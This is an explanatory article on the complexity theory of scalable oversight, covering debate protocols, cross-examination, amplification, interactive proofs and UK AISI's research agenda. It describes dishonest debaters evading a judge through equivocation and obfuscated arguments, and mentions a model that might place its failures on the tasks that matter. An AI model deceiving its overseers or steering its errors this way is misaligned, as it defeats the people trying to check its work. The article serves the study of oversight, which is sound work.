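# Formal guarantees and impossibility results for scalable oversight protocols

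## Oversight as a problem in complexity theory

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot check in full. A scalable oversight protocol is a set of rules that lets a human, or a weaker AI system, judge such work, for example by hearing two AI systems argue about it. Much of the mathematics for analysing these protocols comes from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied situations in which a weak party questions a strong one and has to decide whether to believe the answers, much as a person supervising a capable AI model does.

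Oversight is needed in training because developers improve language models by rewarding good outputs, and someone or something has to judge which outputs are good. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by how hard this is. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour and the model can imitate it. For others, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot, nobody can demonstrate the behaviour, but people can recognise a good attempt. In harder tasks, a person can look at the answer, and even at an explanation of it, and still miss a flaw.

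Legal drafting is the standard example. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions of dollars. A training label for a contract is therefore of little use unless every passage is right, and paying experts to read the whole document is far too expensive. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about the work of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Pfau says that existing methods are inadequate for such tasks even if no model is trying to deceive anyone.

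Mathematicians faced a version of the oversight problem in October 2026, when OpenAI released a large batch of AI-written proofs. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reported that most of the papers were hard to read even for experts. Some of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For those proofs, people only have to confirm that the Lean statement is the theorem they meant, but contracts have no equivalent of Lean.

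### Provers and verifiers

Complexity theory studies protocols between a powerful, untrusted prover and a limited verifier, who decides whether to accept the prover's answer. In oversight, the prover is an AI model and the verifier is usually a human. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) states the two usual requirements for such a protocol. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most some small δ, whatever a dishonest prover does.

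A small logical formula shows both at work. Let x, y and z each be true or false, and write ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬z) ∧ (y ∨ ¬z)

The claim is that the formula has a satisfying assignment, meaning a choice of values that makes all five brackets true. The only one of the eight possible assignments that works is x false, y true, z true. An honest prover sends this assignment, and the verifier checks the five brackets and accepts with certainty. Adding a sixth bracket, (¬y ∨ ¬z), makes the claim false, because the only assignment that satisfies the first five does not satisfy it. Any assignment a dishonest prover sends then fails at least one bracket, so the verifier always rejects and δ is 0.

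With three variables, the verifier needs little help because there are only eight possible assignments. With 300 variables, there are 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, but checking one proposed assignment against 1,200 brackets of three entries each requires looking at only 3,600 entries.

Even that may be more than the judge can read, and reading a sample is a poor substitute. Suppose a dishonest assignment breaks exactly one of the 1,200 brackets and the verifier reads 100 at random. The verifier misses the flaw with probability 11/12. It would take 53 rounds with fresh samples to bring the chance of a miss below 1%, or 5,300 bracket readings, over four times as many as reading every bracket once. The contract with one bad comma has the same structure. Repetition works efficiently only when a single round has a decent chance of catching a false claim. If each round misses with probability 1/3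 and an honest prover never fails, 20 independent rounds bring the error to about 3 in 10 billion.

Nobody has proved that finding a satisfying assignment is hard. The question is equivalent to P versus NP, which Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), calls the biggest open problem in mathematics. A fast method for finding satisfying assignments would give fast methods for tens of thousands of other problems. AI systems have recently changed what is known about the problem's difficulty. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that for formulas with three entries in each bracket, or clause, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI reached a similar result at the same time. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*,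 calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it is no help with 300. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, still puts the probability that P and NP differ at 96%.

The soundness of this simple protocol does not depend on how hard it is to find good assignments, because the verifier rejects a bad one either way. Hardness only explains why the verifier needs a prover.

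### Four classes and a judge

Complexity classes sort yes-or-no problems. This limits them little, because a series of yes-or-no questions can usually recover a full answer. For example, to find an assignment that satisfies a satisfiable Boolean formula, one can ask whether such an assignment exists with x false, set x to false if it does and true if it doesn't, and then repeat the process for y. Four classes matter most for oversight.

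- P contains the problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
- NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a proof of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, as with satisfying assignments.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
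- NEXP contains the problems where every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time, so the proof itself may be exponentially long.

Each class includes the ones above it. For an input of 1,000 symbols, a quadratic algorithm takes a million steps and an exponential one about 10^301.

Irving and colleagues represent the human judge as an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads a statement and outputs one bit, true or false. A model that can only imitate H's answers is limited to problems in P. A model that can propose answers for H to check can solve problems in NP, and two models that debate optimally before H can solve problems in PSPACE.

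The polynomial-time judge represents a supervisor whose effort may grow only moderately with the size of the question. Irving and colleagues describe this correspondence as an analogy, and it is a rough one. An algorithm that takes n^10 steps is polynomial, but no person could carry it out, and people are unreliable at many other tasks in P, such as multiplying thousand-digit numbers. Later protocols give the judge a tighter budget and count the human judgments it uses.

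### Human judgment as an oracle

Unlike any human, the judge H also has a program that somebody could write out. Many classical results about provers and verifiers need that program, but nobody can write down the function that decides whether a contract gives a tenant "reasonable notice"; one can only ask people.

In complexity theory, an oracle is a function that a party can query but cannot inspect. Formally, an oracle O takes a string of l bits and returns one bit, and each query counts as a single step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the oracle to represent human judgment and any other outside feedback the model receives, such as search results or sensor readings. The rest of the computation corresponds to written instructions, which include a query to the oracle wherever a judgment is needed. For a contract with 2,000 clauses, the instructions might be to ask the oracle whether each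 clause is acceptable and to answer yes if all 2,000 replies are yes.

Both sides may query the oracle. A prover's query represents the model predicting what a person would say, based on its training, while a verifier's query requires an actual person to give a judgment. The human labour a protocol requires is therefore measured by the number of queries the verifier makes, and a verifier who reran the contract check would need 2,000 of them. A result relativizes if it still holds when every party gets the same arbitrary oracle, and some of the most famous theorems about single provers do not relativize.

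"Correct" in these theorems means "in agreement with the oracle", so if the human raters share a blind spot, even a sound protocol will certify the resulting errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider oracles that answer randomly, with each answer drawn independently. This is a fair model of lapses in attention but a bad one of shared prejudice, which produces the same mistake each time the question is asked.

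### Debate as a game

In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, two agents see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a judge decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so if one agent wins with probability p, the other wins with probability 1 − p. In their running example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters thought decisive, not a full comparison of the two places.

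Adding an opponent lets the judge check the 300-variable formula by reading one bracket instead of the 5,300 that random sampling needed. Suppose Alice claims that a satisfying assignment exists and Bob denies it. Alice must write down an assignment, Bob may point at one bracket, and the judge reads only that bracket. If Alice's assignment is good, every bracket Bob could point at is true, so she wins. If no good assignment exists, whatever she writes makes some bracket false, and Bob wins by pointing at it. The debate can also establish that no assignment works, even though nobody knows a form of written proof that is always short for such claims.

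This depends on what the debaters can do. If a good assignment exists but is too hard for Alice to find, Bob wins with a false answer. Bob can check 1,200 brackets quickly, but the broken step in a long argument in ordinary language may be much harder to find. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

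Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn that claim into a definition. A debate protocol has two provers, A and B, a verifier V, and two thresholds, c above 1/2 and s below it. If the true answer is yes, an honest A must get V to accept with probability at least c against every possible opponent, including one with unlimited computing time. If the true answer is no, an honest B must keep that probability at or below s, again against every opponent. When c is 1 and s is 0, as in the formula debate, the honest side always wins.

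### Dominant strategies and commitment

A protocol's outcome depends on how the players choose their strategies, and game theory has several notions of a stable outcome. Irving and colleagues use the most familiar, the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. They hope that in every Nash equilibrium of debate, both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The theory of oversight also uses two other notions, and one small game can illustrate both. The first number in each cell is the verifier's payoff and the second is the prover's.

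| | Prover works carefully | Prover cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier checks | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Verifier skips the check | 4, 0 | 2, 1 |

The verifier gets 2 more points when the prover works carefully than when it cuts corners, and loses 1 point by checking. The prover earns 1 point if it works carefully and the verifier checks, or if it cuts corners and the verifier doesn't check.

A dominant strategy is one that is best whatever the other player does. Skipping is dominant for the verifier, since it yields 4 rather than 3 if the prover does not cut corners, and 2 rather than 1 if it does. The prover can work this out, so it cuts corners and the verifier ends up with 2.

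In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, anticipating the other's best reply. If the verifier publicly commits to always checking, the prover's best reply is careful work, and the verifier gets a payoff of 3. The verifier does better by committing to check at random, slightly more than half the time. This is enough to make careful work the prover's best reply, and the verifier then averages almost 3.5.

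A theorem about dominant strategies needs no assumptions about the opponent, while a Stackelberg theorem assumes that the commitment is real and that the follower finds its best reply. The Stackelberg assumptions reasonably describe training one model at length against another that the developers hold fixed. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that moving first brings no advantage in a zero-sum game where random strategies are allowed, so commitment matters only when the players cannot randomise freely or their payoffs are not exact opposites.

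Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition is close to dominance. If the honest side always wins, no strategy can do better against any opponent, so honesty is dominant. If c is only 2/3, honesty guarantees at least a 2/3 chance of winning, but it may not be the best reply to every opponent, because another strategy might beat a particular naive opponent nine times in ten.

### What UK AISI asks of the theory

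UK AISI funds research on these problems through its Alignment Project, launched in 2025. UK AISI says the project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. According to the UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the advisory board includes Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of interactive proofs.

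UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the part of the agenda devoted to this field, sets out three questions: under what conditions do oversight protocols have desirable equilibria, when are such protocols provably impossible, and how can their error be bounded? The table above is a toy case of the equilibrium question, since the same payoffs lead to careless or careful work depending on who can commit. On impossibility, UK AISI wants researchers to find problems that people would want AI to solve but for which a prover and verifier provably cannot guarantee safety. Such a theorem shows designers which assumption they have to change.

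An average error rate gives little information about which tasks a system fails on. Learning theory typically guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε for some small ε. At ε = 0.1%, a system that handles a million tasks fails on about 1,000 of them. Standard theory treats those failures as random draws from the data, but *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*, the institute's wider research agenda, warns that a sufficiently advanced model might control where they occur. Such a model could fail on the 1,000 tasks that matter, whereas random failures could be mostly trivial.

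UK AISI also hopes for a new concept comparable to entropy in information theory. Entropy is computed from the probabilities of a source's messages, and it is a lower bound on the average number of bits per message that any code needs. For four messages with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the bound is 1.75 bits, and a code exists that achieves it. Defining entropy let people calculate the limits of compression, where before they had only a vague sense that some messages carry more information than others. UK AISI suspects that an exact definition of some intuitive notion in AI security would be as useful. The candidates in its agenda include honesty, the independence of pieces of evidence, and the heuristic argument, which is an informal argument made precise enough for a machine to check. UK AISI offers its own definition of honesty, which it calls an "initial guess".

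## What debate can decide, and how much of it the judge must read

The debate about the 300-variable formula took two moves. Alice wrote an assignment, and Bob pointed at a bracket. Longer debates can decide harder problems. Irving and colleagues describe this progression using the symbols ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for every"). If q is the question and H the judge, an NP question has the form ∃x H(q, x), where x is the proposed answer. If an opponent may reply with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so Alice wins if she has a move that survives every reply. Each further move adds another ∃ or ∀. When the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play decides exactly the problems in PSPACE.

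A formula with three variables is enough to play the game:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z)

Alice claims that this statement is true and Bob claims that it is false. Alice chooses x, Bob chooses y, Alice chooses z, and the judge checks the three brackets. The last two brackets both hold only if z is the opposite of y. Alice opens with x true and then sets z to the opposite of Bob's y, so all three brackets hold whatever he chooses. If she opened with x false, Bob would choose y false, which would break the first bracket.

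The order of moves affects whether the statement is true. If Alice must choose z before Bob chooses y, the statement begins ∃x ∃z ∀y. Bob can then copy her z, which makes one of the last two brackets false, so the whole statement is false.

### Why debate reaches PSPACE and no further

The proof that every PSPACE problem has a debate starts with a machine that solves the problem with limited memory. Suppose the machine's state, including its memory, fits into 100 bits. The machine then has at most 2^100 possible states, so it either stops within 2^100 steps or returns to an earlier state and runs forever. We can assume that it stays in the same state once it has stopped, and that only one state means "yes".

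Alice claims that the machine gets from its starting state to the "yes" state in 2^100 steps, and she writes down the state halfway through. If her claim is false, her description of at least one half of the run is wrong, and Bob says which half. Alice writes down the state in the middle of that half, Bob chooses again, and so on. After 100 rounds they are arguing about one step, and the judge checks it by applying the machine's rules once.

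If Alice's original claim is true, she can write the true states, and Bob has no false stretch to choose. If it is false, Bob can choose a false stretch in every round, whatever she writes, and the last step breaks the rules. The honest side therefore always wins. The transcript has 100 states of 100 bits each and 100 one-bit choices, or 10,100 bits in total, for a computation of about 10^30 steps. The same argument covers all of PSPACE with a polynomial p(n) in place of 100.

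Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to counting. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. She says that four are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the upper half, which has only two. Alice now puts one prime in 8 to 11 and two in 12 to 15, and Bob challenges 12 to 15. She puts one in 12 to 13 and one in 14 to 15, and Bob challenges 14 to 15. Alice has to call one of these two numbers prime, so she picks 15, and the judge sees that it is 3 × 5. The judge has only had to check some addition and test whether one number is prime. A debate about the number of primes below 2^1000 would need only 1,000 such challenges.

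Debate cannot decide problems outside PSPACE. A computer can find out who wins under optimal play by trying every possible continuation, one at a time, and backtracking. This may take exponential time, but the computer only has to store the transcript it is currently exploring, which must be short enough for the judge to read. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues give this argument in a footnote in *Writeup*, an account of debate research at OpenAI in late 2019.

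The mathematics is much older than AI debate. *Alternation*, by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981), defines an alternating Turing machine, in which one player chooses the next step in some states and an opponent chooses it in others. The paper proves that such a machine can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that an ordinary machine can solve with polynomial memory. Irving and colleagues take this equivalence from a textbook and use AI models as the players.

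Complexity theorists also studied competing provers long before 2018. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, trace the idea to Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, whose verifier exchanges private messages with two provers who disagree. Feige and Kilian showed that one round of this game decides PSPACE. Polynomially many rounds decide EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, which contains PSPACE and lies within NEXP. But in ordinary debate, each debater sees everything the other has said, and adding rounds never takes the game beyond PSPACE. Hiding information from the debaters can therefore make the judge more powerful.

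### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues devised a way of hiding information because their debates were failing. People who understood a physics puzzle argued about it before a judge who didn't, and the dishonest side often avoided refutation by using a phrase in two senses. In a puzzle about a floating iceberg with air trapped inside, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills over the edge of the tub. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that of the ice and air together does not. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could pick the meaning that made that step correct. The 250-character limit on each argument made the trick hard to explain.

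The halving debate has the same weakness if the machine's state is too big to fit in the transcript. Alice can then give only a vague description of the halfway state, and she can interpret it differently depending on which half Bob challenges.

Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate and quote the answer to the judge. This is impossible with people, but developers can easily restore a model to an earlier point. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it can't tailor its answer to the current dispute.

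A formula with 2^1000 variables shows how much cross-examination adds. Nobody could write the formula out, but suppose a short program produces any bracket from its number. Alice falsely claims that a satisfying assignment exists. In an ordinary debate, Bob would name a bracket and Alice would state the values of its three variables. She could always choose values that satisfy that bracket, even if she would have to make variable 7 true in one bracket and false in another. With cross-examination, Bob questions copies of Alice from before he named the bracket, and asks each copy for the value of one variable. A copy asked about variable 7 cannot tell which bracket is in dispute. If the copies contradict each other, Bob shows the judge the contradiction. If they are consistent, Alice has in effect committed to one assignment with 2^1000 entries, and Bob can name a bracket that it does not satisfy.

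Naming a variable takes 1,000 bits and naming a bracket takes a few thousand, so the judge's work remains modest. Every problem in NEXP can be translated into a formula of this kind, so cross-examination extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP.

Irving and colleagues had already measured how much commitment helps the honest player in a small experiment. Two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed, and the judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels, which the programs revealed in turn. From six random pixels, the judge picked the right digit 59.4% of the time. In debates between an honest player and a liar, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but only 74.4% if the liar could change its answer.

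Barnes and colleagues think that the game with cross-examination, which the NEXP result relies on, has no equilibria. A debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, and the opponent is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates can't coordinate secretly and lose if their moves differ. Without an equilibrium, it is unclear what "optimal play" would mean or what training would converge to. The PSPACE theorem doesn't have this weakness.

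### Amplification, reward modelling and market making

Other proposals for overseeing strong models have their own complexity classes. In amplification, a person answers questions with a model's help, and developers train the model to reproduce those answers. In recursive reward modelling, people evaluate a model's work with the help of other models trained in the same way. In market making, one model predicts what a person will conclude, while another looks for arguments that would change the prediction.

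Hubinger (2020), in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, ranks these proposals by the complexity classes they "access". A proposal accesses a class if, for every problem in the class, the person can follow a polynomial-time strategy that leads any optimally trained model to give the right answer.

| Proposal | Class |
|---|---|
| Imitating the person | P |
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making | EXP |
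| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP |
| Amplification or market making with pointers | R |

R contains every problem that some algorithm solves in finite time, however long. Pointers let people and models refer to texts of any length without reading them in full. The classes are lower bounds, so a proposal may be stronger than its place in the table suggests.

Hubinger's proof for EXP relies on short questions about a long computation. Suppose a machine runs for 2^100 steps and writes symbols into numbered cells. To find the symbol in cell j at time i, the person asks the model about the machine's state and a few cells at time i − 1, then applies one rule. The numbers i and j each take about 100 bits, so every question is short. The person knows the answers at time 0 without asking the model. An optimally trained model gives the same answer as the person to every question, so it is right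 at time 0, then also at time 1, and so on to the end.

This chain has 2^100 links, and one early mistake can spoil every later answer. The halving debate about an equally long computation has 100 rounds. Irving and colleagues had placed amplification at PSPACE because they considered only recursion of polynomial depth. Amplification ranks higher here because it assumes far more about the model's accuracy, so its rank is no reason to prefer it to debate.

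### Optimal play and a tireless judge

Readers of the first version of Hubinger's list attacked the assumptions behind all such rankings. One argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P in practice. The oversight proposals would solve such problems at equilibrium, so no real machine can play the equilibrium strategies. The existing safety arguments are about those strategies, so they do not establish the safety of any model that developers could train. (This assumes that P and PSPACE differ, which nearly all complexity theorists believe.) Hubinger accepted the gist and replied that the proposals need guarantees that also hold away from equilibrium.

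Another reader objected to treating people as polynomial-time algorithms. Complexity classes describe how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, while people have fixed limits. People therefore can't solve some problems in P, but they can find a satisfying assignment for a formula with fewer than ten brackets, even though the general problem is as hard as any in NP. A third reader pointed out that a problem can be in P without anyone having found a fast algorithm for it. An AI system might then be useful for finding one, which would not be apparent from the problem's complexity class.

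The defence in the same discussion was that these theorems are a useful check. A learning algorithm that provably converges under ideal conditions deserves more trust than one that fails even under those conditions. How the proof works also matters. The proofs for amplification and market making have a person simulate a Turing machine one step at a time, which nobody expects to do in practice. The proof for debate has two opponents narrow a large disagreement to a small one, which is what real debates are supposed to do.

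Even so, the debate theorem requires debaters with a great deal of computing power. Alice must know the result of 2^99 steps to write down the true halfway state of a run of 2^100 steps. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that they assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge with limited power who makes no errors. An honest debater with less power may face an obfuscated argument, a problem described in *Debate update*, a later account of the human experiments. The assumptions in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) include the absence of such arguments and human input that rewards correct answers reliably enough.

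The halving debate also fails when the process involves chance. Suppose the question is what typically happens in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and Alice describes a run of 100 heads. Bob can challenge any stretch, but each toss is plausible on its own, so the judge approves an outcome with a probability of about 1 in 10^30. Fixing the random numbers in advance restores the theorem, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real models could learn to play the resulting game, especially for chaotic processes. They leave finding a natural debate protocol for random processes as an open problem.

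### Counting the bits

A judge limited to polynomial time may still have far too much to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore count the bits the judge reads. Let f be a function that takes n bits and returns yes or no. Two provers with unlimited computing power take turns writing bits, one arguing for yes and the other for no. The judge then reads bits one at a time from the input or the transcript, and may choose each position based on the bits already read. The debate query complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number ℓ for which some debate, with a transcript of any length, lets the honest prover always win when the judge reads at most ℓ bits.

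If f depends on all n input bits, the judge must be able to read more than log n bits (logarithms here are to base 2). The judge's first read is always at the same position. The second can be at either of two positions, depending on the first bit, and the third at any of four. A judge who reads ℓ bits can therefore look at no more than 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(ℓ−1) = 2^ℓ − 1 positions across all possible debates. If the judge never looks at some input bit, changing that bit cannot change who wins. So 2^ℓ − 1 must be at least n, which makes ℓ greater than log n. For an input of a million bits, the judge must be able to read at least 20.

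A circuit is a network of gates that each combine two bits into one by a rule such as "and" or "or". Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that DQC(f) is at most log(size) + 3, where size is the number of gates in a circuit that computes f.

Alice and Bob debate the output of a circuit with 2^40 gates, about 1.1 trillion. Alice claims that the circuit outputs 0 and writes down the value of every gate. Bob writes the 40-bit number of one gate. The judge reads those 40 bits, Alice's value for that gate, and her values for its two inputs, 43 bits in all. Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if he chose the output gate and Alice wrote 1 for it. Otherwise Alice wins.

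If the true output is 0, Alice can write the correct values and Bob has no error to point to. If the true output is 1, she must either write 1 at the output or miscompute at least one gate. A person who checked one gate per second would need about 35,000 years for the whole circuit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call this technique cross-examination, although it involves no copies of the debaters. Alice is committed because she has written everything down, which is possible with a trillion gates but not with the 2^1000 variables of the earlier formula.

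For some functions the two bounds are close. Whether a million bits contain an odd number of ones depends on every bit, so the judge needs at least 20 reads. A circuit of 999,999 gates can compute the answer by combining the bits two at a time, so 23 reads are enough.

### Logarithmic reading and PSPACE

The same technique works on the judge's own computation. Suppose a debate has a polynomial-time judge, whose computation fits into a circuit of n^c gates for some constant c. After the debate, Alice writes out that computation gate by gate, and Bob points to an error in it. A new judge checks only one gate and reads at most c log n + 3 bits. Every PSPACE problem has a debate with a polynomial-time judge, so every PSPACE problem also has a debate whose judge reads only O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant times log n.

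The converse also holds, with one qualification. If the judge reads only a log n bits, for a constant a, there are fewer than n^a positions it could look at. The provers can skip every round in which neither bit is at one of these positions, each imagining a move by the opponent and continuing from there, so the debate has polynomial length. A table of polynomial size can list what the judge reads next after each possible series of bits. The qualification is that this table may be different for each input length n, and there may be no program that produces it. Complexity theorists call such a table advice, and PSPACE/poly is the class of problems that can be solved with polynomial memory and polynomial advice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is that debate with O(log n) reads can decide exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly.

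For a million-bit input, the judge needs at least around 20 queries. The upper bound from the proof depends on how much work the judging takes. If the original judge needs a circuit of n^3 gates, the bound is 63 queries, which is still tiny. The paper concludes that around 20 queries are enough however complex the problem, but that figure is only the lower limit.

Tossing coins doesn't help the judge much. A judge who may err with probability up to 1/3 still has to read at least log n − 3 bits if f depends on all its inputs, or 17 for a million-bit input. This 2026 count includes input bits, which matter because the same transcript can arise from two inputs that differ in one bit and have opposite answers. Only a judge who reads that bit can tell them apart. The bound is consistent with an older theorem that doesn't count the input bits the judge reads. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995),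 in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, showed that a judge who tosses O(log n) coins can decide any PSPACE problem after reading a constant number of bits of the debate. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, later made such debates much shorter.

### Why better lower bounds are hard to prove

It would be useful to know which problems require the judge to read more than the minimum. Proving this for a particular problem would also give a lower bound on the size of its circuits. Suppose someone showed that a function in NP has a DQC of at least log n + 6. If its smallest circuit has m gates, the upper bound puts its DQC at no more than log m + 3. So log m is at least log n + 3, and m is at least 8n.

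Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that proving a circuit-size lower bound of 8n for an explicit function would be a breakthrough. The best known bound, from work published in 2002, was about 5n, although many problems in NP presumably need circuits of exponential size. For million-bit inputs, the trivial lower bound on what the judge must read is 20 reads, and the breakthrough bound would be 26.

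They conclude that debate may let a judge decide every problem that an efficient algorithm can solve while reading very little, or that it may offer a new way to prove that circuits must be large. Kol and Raz had already pursued the second possibility using a different measure, which Aaronson and Wigderson proposed in 2009. In that setting, two players each hold half of the input, and two competing provers try to convince them of opposite answers. If every one-round protocol for a function needs more than polylogarithmic communication (more than any fixed power of log n), the function is outside NC, the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly.

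### What a bit costs a person

A bit count doesn't measure how hard the reading is. In the debate about 2^40 gates, 40 of the 43 bits are an address, and the judge then only has to look up a rule for two bits. For a contract with 2,000 clauses, Bob needs 11 bits to point to a clause, and the judge's verdict on it is one bit. But reaching that verdict could take a lawyer an hour, because the lawyer has to read the clause and every definition it relies on.

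A small question can still be hard to judge. Barnes and colleagues found that a claim taken out of its argument loses the context that fixed the meaning of its words. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate that narrows a proof of several thousand pages to one inference about "forgetful functors", a term the judge has never seen. The judge can check the inference by its form alone, but Irving and colleagues ask whether a debater could slip in a flawed statement that looks logical.

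The count also leaves out Alice's trillion-bit transcript and the wiring of the circuit, which the judge must know to find a gate's inputs. If only queries to human judgment are counted, a constant number can be enough however long the computation is, according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the 2023 doubly-efficient debate protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many bits a judge must read when some steps are human judgments instead of gates. A judgment about what counts as "reasonable notice" has no equivalent of the four-row table in which anyone can look up a gate's output.

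## Human judgment as a black box, and what one prover cannot prove

Debate needs two opposing models, one of which has to argue for the truth. A single prover would be simpler, and complexity theorists have known powerful single-prover protocols since 1990. But UK AISI's alignment team doubts that these protocols are useful for oversight. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) quotes the team as saying that "an interactive proof result must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety.

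Nobody has a formula for human judgment, so a protocol can only ask people questions. A theorem whose proof depends on examining every step of a computation therefore gives no guarantee when some of those steps are human judgments. Only theorems that hold for any oracle still apply, with human judgment treated as the oracle.

The team presents this as a heuristic, and it applies only where people do the judging. If a program such as Lean can check everything, there is no black box and the classical theorems apply. A relativizing theorem is also not automatically useful, because the oracle represents the limits of human intuition, but the models have limits too.

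### Why the classical protocol fails

In an interactive proof, one prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a randomized polynomial-time verifier, which must reach the right verdict with probability above 2/3. IP is the class of problems with such proofs. Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that IP equals PSPACE, so a single untrusted prover can establish as much as two debaters can.

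The proof replaces logical formulas with polynomials. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that x ∨ y has four satisfying assignments, when it has three. With true written as 1 and false as 0, the polynomial x + y − xy equals 1 when x ∨ y is true and 0 when it is false, so its sum over the four assignments is the number of satisfying ones. The verifier calculates modulo 101 and can evaluate the polynomial at any number from 0 to 100, such as x = 37, whereas the formula is defined only for 0 and 1.

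The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a polynomial in x. The true answer is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs a total of 4, so it sends a false polynomial, say 2x + 1. The verifier picks a random x, say 37, where the true value is 38 and the prover's is 75. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the lie had at most a 1 in 101 chance of going unnoticed. The prover must now defend 75 as the sum over y when x is 37, and it sends a false line in y. The verifier picks y = 52 at random and computes x + y − xy itself, getting 84 modulo 101. The prover's line gives a different number unless the prover is lucky. Its chance of being lucky in either round is at most 2/101, and a larger prime makes the chance negligible.

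The last calculation fails when a human judgment replaces x ∨ y. Suppose a lawyer judges whether a landlord gave reasonable notice, where x is 1 if the notice was in writing and y is 1 if it came a month ahead. The lawyer can answer for the four possible kinds of notice, but the verifier needs an answer for x = 37 and y = 52, which doesn't describe any notice. With only four cases, the verifier could ask about them all, but 100 yes-or-no features would give 2^100 cases.

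No cleverer proof can avoid this problem for oracles in general. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that IP and PSPACE differ for almost every oracle, meaning with probability 1 if a coin toss decides each of the oracle's answers. Their example is whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of the strings of length n. A machine with little memory can work this out by going through all the strings and keeping one bit that records whether the count so far is odd. For n = 100, a verifier who asks about a million strings has a chance below 10^−24 of asking about one particular string picked at random. Changing the oracle's answer on that string reverses the correct verdict, but unless the verifier asks about it, a prover who sends the same messages as before still convinces the verifier.

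Chang and colleagues extend the result to several cooperating provers, so adding provers on the same side doesn't help. The limit comes entirely from the margin of confidence required of the verifier. If the verifier need only be right with probability above 1/2, by however little, one prover is enough to decide all of PSPACE with any oracle. But that margin can be far too small for repetition to produce a reliable verdict.

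### Why debate passes the test

The halving debate treats the oracle as a black box. It ends with a dispute about one step of the machine, and if that step is a question to the oracle, the judge asks the question. *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) states that, for every oracle, debate decides exactly PSPACE if the judge may read the whole transcript. The theorem counts the text of a question as part of the machine's limited memory. Otherwise, the machine could ask exponentially long questions, and the theorem would fail trivially because no judge could read them.

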